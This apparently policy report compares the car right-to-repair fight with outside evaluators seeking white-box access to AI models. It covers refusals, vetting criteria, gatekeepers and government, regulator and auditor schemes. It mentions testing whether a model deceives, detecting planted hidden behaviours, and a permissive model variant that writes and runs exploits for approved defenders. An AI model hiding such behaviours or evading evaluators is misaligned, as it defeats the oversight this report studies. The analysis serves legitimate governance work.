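At the hearing on 3 February 2026, the judges seemed uneasy about the state's answer. The Alliance argued that if manufacturers can obey the law only by removing telematics, the law forces them out of the market for cars that have it. One judge called this "a very good point" and said she was "troubled" (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). Other judges noted that manufacturers could still sell cars in the state, though without a feature that the safety regulator considers important. The court suggested mediation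 to find a technical solution. Massachusetts declined three weeks later because its attorney general had no power to amend the statute and expected mediation to waste time.

*Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports that the appeals court still had not ruled by 24 August 2026. It also describes events in Maine, where the Alliance had sued in January 2025. The governor vetoed one set of changes to the state's law and in April 2026 signed another, LD 2211. LD 2211 keeps most of the duty to share telematics data, creates a commission to oversee compliance and gives manufacturers until 1 September 2027 to provide the access platform. In August, the Alliance announced that it would continue its lawsuit and file a new version of its complaint by 2 October.

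As introduced in February 2025, the federal REPAIR Act would have given owners and the garages they chose the same data as dealerships, including data that cars send wirelessly. In May 2026, a House committee removed the wireless provisions and advanced the rest as part of a larger bill. The amended version would turn the industry's voluntary promises into law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. Legislators had thus found it easiest to settle the dispute over access through the diagnostic port, where the security objection had always been weakest.

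### Questions for a developer that refuses white-box access

Suppose the team checking the deception claim now asks for white-box access without the ability to copy the weights. It wants to work on the developer's machines, reading all the model's activations and fine-tuning a separate copy. The developer refuses, saying only that white-box access is an unacceptable security risk. The team could draw five questions from the car dispute. The answers in this table are invented.

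| Question | An answer that settles nothing | An answer that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| What specific threat does the refusal prevent? | White-box access is dangerous | A fine-tuning job could run code that reads the weights from memory |
| Does the same limit apply to the company's own staff and partners? | We trust our staff | Forty employees can run these jobs, and no contractor can |
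| Would a narrower safeguard work? | No arrangement is completely safe | Activations are available now; fine-tuning has to wait for an isolated system |
| Who checked the claim? | Our security team | An outside security firm read the threat analysis in confidence |
| When will the company review it? | When the technology is ready | In 60 days, or sooner if the isolated system passes its tests |

Naming a specific threat is the most useful of these answers because the others depend on it. The manufacturers' 2020 complaint grouped data and vehicle systems together, and "disaster" is too vague to design a safeguard against. Once NHTSA narrowed its concern to remote commands sent to many cars at once, the two governments found an option both accepted. "White-box access" also covers several abilities with different risks, so the developer should say which of them it is refusing and, if it fears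 theft, how the weights would leak.

Members of Congress saw a double standard when manufacturers gave their own staff and partners remote access but denied it to garages. But a manufacturer can reply that someone has to run the system, and that each additional login is another that could be stolen. Dealerships are a fairer comparison because they do the same work as garages, and most manufacturers told GAO that dealerships got no telematics data either.

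The fairest comparison for an outside evaluator is with the AI developer's own safety researchers and any contractors or suppliers who have similar access. If a contractor working from another city can fine-tune the model, the developer should explain why an outside evaluator in its own building can't. There may be an adequate reason, such as monitoring that covers only company laptops, but the developer could often extend such controls to the evaluator.

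A company can also meet a demand for equal access by removing access for everyone. Subaru and Kia did this by switching off telematics, which left garages with no new data and drivers with fewer safety features. A developer could similarly remove log-probabilities from its public interface and then tell evaluators that no outsider has them. The team should therefore ask what the developer's own researchers use, the comparison behind Apollo Research's request for parity. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach to tractors, according to Law360's *FTC, States Settle John Deere Right-To-Repair Case*. John Deere agreed to give farmers and independent technicians the repair resources that it gives its authorised dealers.

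A narrower safeguard must remove enough of the threat and still let the outsider do the job. Bluetooth meets both requirements if the job is repairing a car that has already arrived, but it doesn't let a repairer compete with a dealership to diagnose the car first. The AI team should check any compromise it is offered against the same two requirements. An interface that returns activations from a few layers may be enough for a lie detector, but the team can't use it to test whether fine-tuning brings back a behaviour that safety training suppressed. If the developer offers that interface in place of fine-tuning, the team should say which claims it can no longer check.

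The evaluation team has more room to compromise than Massachusetts did. The state's attorney general could not rewrite a law that voters had approved, so the choice in court was close to all or nothing. The team can quickly split its request, accept access to the activations now, and keep arguing for the rest.

Checking the claim requires someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the answer. The car dispute shows that secrecy need not prevent this. The district judge tried to keep confidential details out of her decision, issued it under seal, and gave both sides two days to propose redactions before she published it. An AI developer could likewise show its threat analysis to a security specialist whom both sides accept, and the specialist could publish only a conclusion. The choice of question matters as much as the choice of reviewer. The judge ruled on whether two laws conflicted,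 so her decision does not prove that open telematics are safe. A specialist should answer only whether the named threat is real for the specific request once the offered safeguards are in place.

Even regulators' claims need checking. NHTSA is independent of the manufacturers and has expertise, but it changed its position on preemption within ten weeks, after talking to the state about what the law required. If a government agency supports a developer's refusal, the team should ask whether the agency has considered the actual request or only the phrase "white-box access".

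A refusal without a review date can become permanent through delay alone. Almost six years after the Massachusetts vote, the manufacturers and the state were still waiting for an appeals court decision, and the state did not enforce the law for the first two and a half years. Manufacturers did not have to win the argument to keep control of the data during that time. AI developers replace their models far more often, so even a six-month dispute could outlast the model in question. A developer that refuses access should therefore set a review date within weeks and say what would change its answer. If the obstacle is unfinished engineering work, the developer can also name a person responsible for finishing it.

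The answers to these questions can also support a refusal. A developer has a good case if it names a credible way for its fine-tuning system to leak weights, applies the same limit to its contractors, offers activations in the meantime, lets an outsider check the problem and sets a date. The team should then accept the refusal.

### Where cars are a poor guide

The biggest difference between cars and AI models is that a car manufacturer can still fix a security flaw after someone exploits it. When researchers took over a Jeep, the manufacturer could recall the affected cars. A recall would not have undone a fatal crash, but it could prevent the next one. An AI developer has no such remedy once someone has copied its weights. It can therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence of safety before letting an evaluator take a copy of the weights than a car manufacturer can before opening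 a diagnostic port. When evaluators work through an interface, the difference matters only to the extent that the interface could leak the weights.

The likely attackers differ between cars and AI models. NHTSA worried about malicious actors abroad, but car thieves and pranksters were always a more ordinary threat to a garage's login. Frontier models are valuable to governments, and a state-sponsored group can spend years trying to compromise one evaluator. The developer may have learned of such a threat from an intelligence agency and be unable to share the details with an outside specialist. A government body with the right clearances may then have to check the developer's claim, and the evaluator will learn only the result.

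Evaluators also have different aims from garages. A garage and a manufacturer both want the car to work, though the manufacturer stands to lose repair income to the garage. An evaluator takes no customers from an AI developer, but it may find a fault that delays a release or contradicts a public claim. Compared with a car maker, a developer therefore has less to fear from competition and more to fear from the findings, and it can describe either fear as a security concern.

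The access needed to evaluate an AI model is also harder to specify than the access needed to repair a car. A mechanic can consult a manual, and an independent garage needs roughly the same access as a dealership. An evaluator looking for hidden behaviour may not know which tool it needs until it sees the first results, so it is difficult to write a narrow safeguard in advance. Evaluators also have no customer who can authorise their access. The Massachusetts law rests on the idea that car owners may choose who repairs their cars. An AI model belongs to its developer, so evaluators have to rely on the developer's consent, a legal duty or the public's interest in knowing whether the developer's claims are true.

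Some differences make the evaluator's request easier to grant. The AI team has only six members, so the developer can vet each of them, while a state that opens telematics to independent repair has to plan for thousands of unfamiliar garages. An evaluator can also fine-tune a copy of the model that the public never uses, rather than sending commands to a car that somebody is about to drive away, as a garage does. The nearest equivalent of NHTSA's fear about remote commands is a test in which an AI agent can reach the internet, as in the incidents of August 2026.

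## How independent car repairers are authorised

Even when a car manufacturer accepts that outsiders need access, somebody has to decide which outsiders get it. The choice hardly matters for ordinary error codes, because a stranger can do little harm with them. It matters much more for key codes and for resets of the immobiliser, the electronic lock that stops the engine from starting unless the car recognises the key. Locksmiths need codes to replace lost keys, and mechanics who replace certain electronic parts may have to reset the immobiliser before the car will start, but a thief could use the same codes to steal the car.

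These people all carry out the same steps, so the car can't distinguish those who have the owner's agreement from those who don't. Somebody therefore has to check who is asking for the code and whether the owner wants the work done. Scherer notes that US federal law requires mechanics to be certified only for work on air conditioning, and state rules vary, so that person can't always rely on a mechanic's licence.

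### The American register

In the United States, the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF) keeps a register of people who may program keys, retrieve security codes and order parts a thief could use. Manufacturers, repairers, locksmiths and toolmakers take part in the nonprofit, which has run the register since 2007, according to Autobody News' *Bridge OEM Collision Repair Info Gap, Prevent High-Tech Car Theft with NASTF*. Manufacturers keep the codes on their own websites and sell them to registered professionals. According to NASTF's *VSP Registry (SDRM)*, many manufacturers also use the register to control immobiliser resets, some programming work and access through security gateways like the one in the Fiat Chrysler case.

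Applicants send a US or Canadian driving licence, proof that they own the business or work there full time, and evidence that the business is in good standing. They name two professional references, who can't be relatives, and undergo a criminal background check. Their insurance agent must send NASTF proof of liability cover of at least $500,000 per event and $1 million in total. Anyone who obtains key codes also needs a personal locksmith's licence wherever local law requires one, though NASTF exempts repairers who use only immobiliser codes. The application costs $100 and the two-year licence $335, and approval typically takes two to three weeks.

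Registered professionals log in with a phone app. Each account works with one phone only, and the phone has to share its location, which makes it harder to lend an account to a colleague.

Suppose a driver loses her only car key and calls a registered locksmith. He checks her driving licence and registration papers, buys the code from the manufacturer and makes a new key. He also has to upload both documents with a form for that transaction. NASTF's *Choosing a D-1 Form* recommends gathering the information before starting the work, and warns that an unresolved transaction more than five days old will lock the account. Even if he does no work, he has to give a detailed reason for requesting the code, according to NASTF's *D1 Issue*.

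Other jobs require different evidence. A locksmith at a repossession lot uploads the bank's order, and one who works on a rental fleet uploads a signed invoice or work order with the car's identification number and location. A professional hired by a manufacturer to work on cars in transit gets a single 14-day period of access and may not share it with anyone else on the team.

Because of the five-day limit, a professional can obtain a code before anybody has seen the owner's papers. The form therefore doesn't stop a dishonest member from getting a code, but it does leave a record tied to a person whose identity NASTF has checked and who could lose their livelihood. This probably deters someone with a business to protect but does little to deter someone who joined to steal cars, so the register depends heavily on its checks on applicants.

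The identity rules also exclude some honest customers. NASTF does not accept passports, foreign identity documents or state identity cards from a car's owner, so an owner without a US or Canadian driving licence can't meet the requirements of the standard customer form.

NASTF can withdraw access by locking an account or suspending its holder, and a credential lapses if the holder doesn't renew it. Under NASTF's *Returns and Refunds Policy*, applicants who fail the background screening get back everything except the application fee, but NASTF keeps the whole payment if they lied or had been suspended before.

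Mechanics who seldom need a security code can avoid full registration. They pay a one-time fee of $45, go through a lighter check and send the job to a specially credentialed professional, who examines the documents and does the work remotely. This limits the number of people with direct access without turning away every small garage.

In May 2019 the register had almost 4,000 users. A recent move to a new computer system had revealed that the old one misreported the number of active memberships and contained many expired accounts. NASTF's guidance for applicants does not give the number of applicants refused, members suspended or thefts involving a registered professional, figures that would help show how well the register keeps thieves out.

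NASTF also manages the dispute process under the 2014 memorandum, which lets garages complain that a manufacturer has withheld repair data. GAO reviewed a set of these complaints and found several from garages that could not diagnose cars, but it could not tell how common the problem was. In their January 2025 lawsuit against Maine, reproduced by Collamore and Roberts in *Automotive Right to Repair in Maine*, manufacturers claimed that in ten years nobody had sued over access to data or even taken a dispute through to the end. They offered this as evidence that the memorandum works, but it is equally consistent with garages finding a formal dispute not worth the trouble. Nine of the 14 independent repair businesses and associations that GAO interviewed described limits on the data they could get.

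NASTF is often criticised because manufacturers help to govern and fund it. This criticism applies more to the dispute process than to the register. A garage with a complaint against a manufacturer has to take it to a body that manufacturers help to govern, whereas most of the register's criteria are facts that anyone can check, such as an insurance policy or a licence.

### The European inspection scheme

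The European Union wrote its criteria into law. A 2021 regulation from the European Commission, Delegated Regulation 2021/1244, set out a scheme known as SERMI, short for security-related repair and maintenance information. It covers what a repairer needs in order to work on the features that prevent a car's theft or help to track and recover a stolen one. The regulation divides the gatekeeper's job among several organisations:

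1. A national accreditation body, which does the same for laboratories and inspectors in other fields, checks that an inspection body is competent and impartial.
2. A garage applies to an accredited inspection body, which checks that it does genuine automotive business, carries liability insurance and has no relevant criminal record.
3. The inspection body separately authorises each employee who will handle security data. A garage's approval does not cover everyone who works there.
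4. An organisation called a trust centre gives each authorised employee a digital certificate.
5. When the employee logs in to a manufacturer's website, the manufacturer asks the trust centre whether the certificate is still valid, and then releases the data.

An approval lasts five years, and the inspection body makes at least one unannounced visit in that time. If the body withdraws an authorisation, the trust centre revokes the certificate and the employee loses access to every manufacturer's security data at once. A garage can appeal against a decision. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, requires them to have an appeals process in which someone who took no part in the original inspection makes or approves the ruling on the appeal.

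Under this arrangement the manufacturer holds the data but doesn't judge the applicant. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in the Fiat Chrysler case that manufacturers may not impose conditions beyond those in the regulation. Garages have to pay inspection fees and complete paperwork for this independent approval. A garage that resets an immobiliser twice a year may decide that approval isn't worth the money and send the work to a dealership, which the rules on repair data were meant to prevent.

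### The Massachusetts clause

The American register and SERMI deal mainly with theft. The law that Massachusetts voters approved in 2020 covers access to a car's diagnostic systems in general. It bars manufacturers from requiring their own authorisation for that access unless the authorisation system is standardised across all makes and models and "administered by an entity unaffiliated with a manufacturer".

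The clause permits such a body but doesn't make anyone responsible for creating it. It also doesn't specify who would pay for the body, what it would check or who would hear appeals. Garages did not need a gatekeeper, and manufacturers that wanted one would have had to agree on a single system with all their competitors and hand it to an outsider while they were asking a court to strike down the law.

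The Auto Care Association's *Technical Solutions to Support Automotive Right to Repair* describes how one could work. The car's owner proves her identity on a website and gives a garage permission for a certain repair and a certain time. An authorisation service then issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that lists the commands the garage may send. Before obeying a command, the car checks the following:

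- whether the signature on the token is genuine;
- whether a service on the car's own list of trusted services issued it;
- whether the token is meant for this car and is still in date;
- whether the command is one that the token allows.

The car's own safety rules still apply, so it can block some tests unless it is parked, or let a remote garage read data but not send commands. The association suggests that a company such as AutoAuth, which already vets garages and technicians, could issue the tokens.

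The protocol behind this proposal came from a standards group whose members include BMW, Ford, General Motors and Toyota, which makes it harder for manufacturers to dismiss the idea as technically impossible. However, the proposal is set out in slides from a trade group that campaigns for access. The slides show that the components of such a system exist, but nobody has demonstrated one that works across every make.

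The slides also describe a manufacturer revoking an authorisation service that was not following policy, but they do not specify who writes the policy or who decides that a service has broken it. This is awkward for a scheme that is supposed to be independent, because a manufacturer with that power could cut off every garage the service had approved. But the manufacturer does need some way to act within minutes if attackers take over the service. A fair compromise would let the manufacturer suspend the service at once and require an outside reviewer to confirm or lift the suspension within days.

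The manufacturers' appeal was still undecided in August 2026. The clause remained law, but there was no standard authorisation system for it to apply to.

### How Maine's gatekeeper became an adviser

Under Maine's law, which more than 84% of voters approved in November 2023, the state's attorney general was responsible for creating the body and had to choose an independent entity that no manufacturer or group of manufacturers controlled. This test is looser than the one in Massachusetts. Manufacturers would have a seat on the entity, alongside parts makers, parts distributors, independent garages and dealers, but could not control it.

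The entity was to manage secure access to data from every car sold in the state, adopt standards and develop rules for accrediting organisations, but the law gave it no budget. The state's official cost estimate, sent to voters before the ballot, included about $65,000 a year for a half-time lawyer to enforce the law and nothing for running the entity.

The attorney general never designated the entity. In 2024 the legislature told him to convene a working group on what powers the entity should have, and he decided to wait for the group's advice. The law's telematics deadline came first, and on 2 January 2025 he notified dealers that cars sold in Maine would need the new access platform from 5 January. The manufacturers sued on 31 January.

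The manufacturers argued that they had to either let anybody into a car's diagnostic systems, including hackers, or break the law and risk $10,000 per violation. The law barred them from requiring their own authorisation for access, and the only body that could lawfully run an authorisation system did not exist. This was a strong argument for delaying enforcement, but not an argument against a neutral gatekeeper. The manufacturers themselves asked the court to block enforcement until the state had created one and they had had time to adapt.

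Less than four weeks later, the Automotive Right to Repair Working Group's *Report Pursuant to Resolves 2023, ch. 171* (2025) recommended that the entity neither hold vehicle data nor control access to it, and that it only advise at first. The group, which included manufacturers, garages, parts companies, a dealer and privacy advocates, met ten times and agreed on this unanimously. Members and the public had worried about privacy and security if third parties could get at the data. Manufacturers would decide how to provide access and would remain responsible for its security. The group also decided against vetting garages or requiring outside authentication services for the time being, but thought a future commission might reconsider if garages ran into obstacles.

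In *Testimony in Support of L.D. 2211*, Taub, the state's chief deputy attorney general, called the group's unanimity "a remarkable achievement". It is easier to understand given that garages would have direct access without going through a new body, and manufacturers would keep control of the design. The group could also agree partly because it put off the hardest question, how to tell a garage from a thief. It admitted that the role it proposed might not be entirely consistent with the one voters had approved.

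The legislature adopted the group's proposals in 2026 through LD 2211. The Maine Legislature's *Right to repair*, the statute as it stood in October 2026, replaces the independent entity with a 12-member commission appointed by the governor. Three members represent manufacturers, one represents dealers, six represent independent garages, parts companies and toolmakers, and one is a cybersecurity expert. The last is a member of the public, who chairs the commission. The commission tries to settle complaints informally and can refer them to the attorney general, who may seek up to $10,000 per violation. Owners and garages can also sue.

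The amended law lets a manufacturer require authorisation as long as the system is standard across all makes and models. An independent body no longer has to run it. The commission's first report is due in January 2028, four and a half months after manufacturers must provide the access platform, so the commission will have little experience to draw on.

Maine still restricts access to the data that thieves want most. Manufacturers may leave the information needed to reset an immobiliser out of their ordinary repair data, but they must then release it through NASTF's system or another that is "known, reliable and accepted". The state gave up on a neutral body of its own and continued to rely on NASTF, which manufacturers help to govern.

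### What makes a body neutral

These schemes define neutrality differently, and a body can be independent in one respect but not another. Five questions help distinguish them, and also apply to any body that might decide which outside evaluators may examine an AI model.

| | NASTF's register | SERMI | Massachusetts clause | Maine's 2026 commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | A nonprofit that manufacturers help to govern | National accreditation bodies accredit the inspectors | Not specified, but no affiliation with a manufacturer | The governor |
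| Who pays? | Applicants and, in part, manufacturers | Applicants | Not specified | The state, within existing resources |
| Who writes the criteria for applicants? | NASTF | The European Commission | Not specified | Nobody, as it vets no one |
| Who hears appeals or complaints? | NASTF manages disputes with manufacturers | The inspection body, through someone new to the case | Not specified | The commission, then the attorney general or a court |
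| May the manufacturer add conditions? | Yes, including its own prices | Very few | Not its own authorisation | Yes, if its authorisation is standard across all makes |

Appointment rules can either exclude manufacturers from the body or include them but let the other members outvote them. A strict reading of "unaffiliated" would probably rule out NASTF, the only American body with long experience of this work. Maine's commission includes manufacturers, so it can draw on their knowledge, and gives neither side a majority, though the independent repair industry holds exactly half the seats. The ability to outvote manufacturers matters only if the body makes decisions, and Maine's commission has no power to admit or refuse anyone.

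An authorising body that depends on manufacturers for money can be biased towards refusing applicants, and one that depends on applicants' fees can be biased towards approving them. NASTF's refund policy adds slightly to the pressure to approve, because it returns the $335 licence fee to applicants who fail the background screening, unless they lied or had an earlier suspension. European inspection bodies also depend on garages for business, but an accreditation body can put a lax inspector out of business. Charging every applicant the same fee, whatever the result, would remove much of the problem.

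Written criteria limit how much harm a biased authorising body can do. If the criteria are a clean criminal record and $1 million of insurance, a refused applicant who meets them can show that the decision was wrong. That is hard to show, even in a good appeals process, when the test is whether an applicant seems trustworthy. For the same reason, it also matters that applicants get the reasons for a refusal in writing and that someone who didn't make the original decision hears the appeal.

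Companies can undo the benefits of an authorisation scheme if they are free to add their own conditions. NASTF's approval gives a locksmith the right to buy codes from manufacturers, but each manufacturer sets its own price and runs its own website. In the survey by Wiens and colleagues, who campaign for repair access, each repair that needed a manufacturer's software took mechanics a median of about 1.25 hours of buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. An AI evaluator could face the same difficulty if a neutral body approved it within two weeks but the developer then took two months to issue a login.

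## Deciding who qualifies and who rules on it

NASTF can approve a locksmith by checking his identity, insurance and criminal record. Nobody has settled on similar checks for people who want to examine an AI model, and almost any sensible requirement would exclude someone who could do the work well.

Suppose two applicants ask to test the claim that a model doesn't deceive its users. Each wants to read one layer of the model's activations and fine-tune a separate copy. One applicant is a university group of a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students, one of them a foreign national. It has published a new way of detecting lies, and it pays for computing partly with credits the developer donated. The other is an established evaluator with 40 staff, a secure office and contracts with three frontier developers. Several of its staff used to work for one of those developers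 and still own shares in it.

| Criterion | A strict version | University group | Established evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Several completed evaluations of frontier models | Fails, because nobody has given it access before | Passes |
| Security practice | An audited security programme for the whole organisation | Fails, because thousands of people share the university's network | Passes |
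| Funding | No more than 10% of income from any one developer | Depends on how the donated credits count | Fails |
| Conflicts of interest | No shares in the developer and no recent job there | Passes | Loses some of its most experienced staff |
| Nationality or clearance | Citizens with a security clearance | Probably loses everyone | Loses its foreign staff and anyone without a clearance |
| Defined purpose | A fixed list of tests | Struggles, because its method is exploratory | Passes with its standard tests |

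A record of past evaluations is easy to check, but a group can't build one until somebody gives it access. A gatekeeper could instead test applicants by giving them models with known hidden behaviours, like the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues trained, and counting how many behaviours each applicant finds. The gatekeeper would need unpublished models, because applicants could practise on published ones. A good score would show only that an applicant can find planted behaviours.

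Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could take limited technical roles under an accredited lead. The university group could then bring its lie detector to the established evaluator's project, although the evaluator would control the report.

Security rules can be lighter for applicants who will store nothing sensitive. An established name does not guarantee good practice, as the incidents OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 happened at a specialist company and a government institute. A gatekeeper learns more by asking how the applicant will contain the proposed test than by asking for a certificate.

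Funding limits are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, or seven for a 15% limit. The established evaluator has three clients, and only a few companies develop frontier models. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and add that auditors could reduce their dependence by also working for other kinds of client.

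They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit, but let others take part if they disclose theirs. Many experts own equity in frontier developers, so a complete ban could leave too few people to do the work. Someone who recently worked for the developer could do a narrow technical job but not lead the audit. The university group may have a less visible conflict of interest if one of its students hopes to work for the developer after graduating.

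Nationality rules are the bluntest of the six. RUSI reports that when the US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, the company cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. Requiring a security clearance makes sense when an evaluator must handle classified information, as in some weapons tests. Testing whether a model lies doesn't involve classified information, so requiring a clearance for it would exclude people without protecting any secrets.

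Requiring applicants to state a purpose is reasonable, because without one nobody can tell whether a request is excessive. The gatekeeper should ask what question the applicant wants to answer and allow the methods to change.

Several mild criteria can together exclude most capable applicants. If each of six criteria admits 80% of them, independently of the others, only about 26% (0.8^6) pass all six. In practice, the same applicants tend to pass several criteria, because an organisation with money can afford security audits, lawyers and experienced staff. More than 26% would then pass, but most of those would be large organisations.

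### Four candidates for the job

The developer, the government, a specialised regulator or a system of licensed auditors could apply these criteria. Each option has a working example or a detailed proposal.

| Who rules | Criteria | Reasons for a refusal | Appeal | Speed | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as in OpenAI's cyber programme | Published in outline | No details of the checks | None, though some applicants may try again | Can be immediate | A mistake that nobody will explain or correct |
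| US government, under its 2026 framework | Unpublished | None published | None published | Up to 30 days to review a model; no published limit for applicants | Decisions that depend on political relationships |
| Regulator, as under the EU's Digital Services Act | Set out in law | Given to the applicant | Through national law | Up to 80 working days | Approval arrives after the question has gone stale |
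| Licensed auditors, as in a US bill | Set out in the bill and later regulations | Based on findings the bill lists | No special procedure | Perhaps 18 months before developers must use one | Auditors who want to please the companies that hire them |

### When the developer decides

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a product called Daybreak, is the best-documented example of a developer vetting outsiders on a large scale, though it selects security defenders rather than evaluators. Approved defenders get models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks for a working attack on a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines, and the version for approved defenders writes the attack. When the user then asks the model to run it on a live target, that version also declines, and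 only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it, on a test server.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gained two tiers on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but they must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Daybreak Red, which unlocks the more permissive models, is open only to approved businesses and other organisations, and access to the strongest cyber model requires further approval. OpenAI also weighs "risk considerations" and an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but does not publish how much each factor counts. Members of the university group could apply individually for Blue but not for Red.

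Approval can be very quick because software does much of the checking, but the process works badly for applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. According to OpenAI's help page, support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and still being refused, although a colleague on the same team had been approved. OpenAI's representative replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. According to the current help page, applicants can now try again if the system offers the option.

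One user's complaint is weak evidence, and this applicant suspected that an earlier application to the wrong version of the programme had caused the trouble. But OpenAI has apologised for removing access from some Daybreak Blue users while it corrected a technical problem. It told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of success. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one of them wrote that he had held approval for more than a month, reapplied as instructed, and was then found ineligible. Support told him it could not restore his earlier approval.

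OpenAI has a fair argument for keeping the details of its checks secret, because they would help impostors pass. It could still tell an applicant whether the problem was identity, account security, location or perceived risk. An outside reviewer could see the rest in confidence.

Secrecy would do more damage if a developer used the same process to choose evaluators. OpenAI has little to fear from a defender who finds vulnerabilities in someone else's software, but an evaluator may find faults in OpenAI's own model. If OpenAI refused an evaluator without explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluator had failed a security check or had previously published something embarrassing to the company.

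### When the government decides

An executive order of June 2026 asked US developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The resulting framework also affects who else may use them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their cyber models. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve AI releases.

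Both descriptions could be accurate in a narrow sense. No statute requires a developer to submit its list, but the June order against Anthropic showed what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

The list of approved organisations matters to evaluators as well as defenders, because a group that isn't on it can't run even black-box tests on a restricted model. De Mooy expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lack the standing to negotiate a place on the list. The university group would not know what to put in its application or where to send it.

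A government has advantages as a gatekeeper. It may know of a foreign intelligence operation against a particular evaluator, and it can share this with its own officials more easily than with anyone outside. It also has no commercial interest in a favorable report. De Mooy accepts that some government review is reasonable and that parts of it should stay classified.

However, De Mooy disputes the claim that the criteria must be secret too. For decades, the US government has published its export control thresholds, such as the strength of encryption that needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A rule requiring approved evaluators to meet a specified security standard and disclose certain funding would not reveal how officials detect spies. She also wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority and a deadline after which a model goes ahead by default. The deadline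 would suit model reviews better than applications from evaluators, because automatic approval could admit a thief whenever officials were busy.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the informal process is in some ways worse than formal licensing. A licensing agency would have to follow procedures set by Congress and defend its reasons. Anthropic got its models back after private talks, and the public never learned what standard the models had failed or later met. Cato generally opposes heavy regulation, so its preference for a statute here carries more weight.

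Government institutes avoid part of the problem by doing the testing themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI don't depend on developers' fees, and they can employ people with clearances. But they can lack money and political freedom. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. AISI, by contrast, published a detailed account of its own failure in August. Independence from developers therefore doesn't guarantee that an institute will publish its findings.

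These institutes can also disagree with outsiders about what is worth testing. If they become the only bodies with deep access, a group with a new method will have to persuade a government to try it.

### When a regulator vets researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the decision to a regulator that neither owns the data nor does the research. The Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, and gives researchers no general right to an AI model's activations. But its procedure deals with the same conflict between scrutiny and security, in these steps:

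1. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, which means Ireland for many of the largest platforms.
2. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding and can protect the data. The project must need the data it asks for and must study risks to society in the EU or the measures against them. The researcher also promises to publish the results free of charge.
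3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. It has 80 working days from the application to do so or to explain why it can't.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose another way of meeting the request.
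5. The coordinator rules on the platform's objection within 15 days.

The fourth step would have helped in the car dispute and would help with AI. A developer could still object that fine-tuning access might leak the weights, but it would have to name an alternative, and someone else would decide whether it was good enough.

The criteria favour the university group over the established evaluator, which usually has the advantage. The university group fits them well, but it would have to show that it can protect the data and that the donated credits don't compromise its independence. The established evaluator might fail because its income comes from the industry it would study. A commercial company would have trouble even qualifying as a research organisation.

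The vetting route opened on 29 October 2025, when its detailed rules took effect. Researchers who want only public data use a related route and apply to the platform itself. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act, partly for obstructing these researchers. In October it had reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made such requests too burdensome. These cases support taking the decision away from the company, but they don't show how well regulators handle the harder requests for non-public data.

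Time is the main obstacle to copying the procedure for AI. Eighty working days is four times as long as the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for a whole evaluation. A regulator could shorten the wait by vetting a group once, with approval lasting several years, and then ruling only on whether each new project is justified. SERMI already separates a garage's approval from its individual requests for data.

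The EU's AI Act provides a more direct route to AI models. RUSI notes that the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission chooses the experts, and the developer has to cooperate. But the experts work on the Commission's questions, so the university group can't use this route to study its own.

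### When licensed auditors do the work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would create auditors called independent verification organisations, which an official in the Commerce Department would license. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

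An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The official could approve the plan only after finding all of it adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Read literally, the independence requirement could exclude nearly everyone with experience, including the established evaluator. The department would have to define independence in regulations. Expert panels could advise the department on licences.

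Once licensed, a verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The developer would have to provide unredacted records, access to systems, and staff interviews. It could impose only reasonable security rules, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would describe any serious limits in its report.

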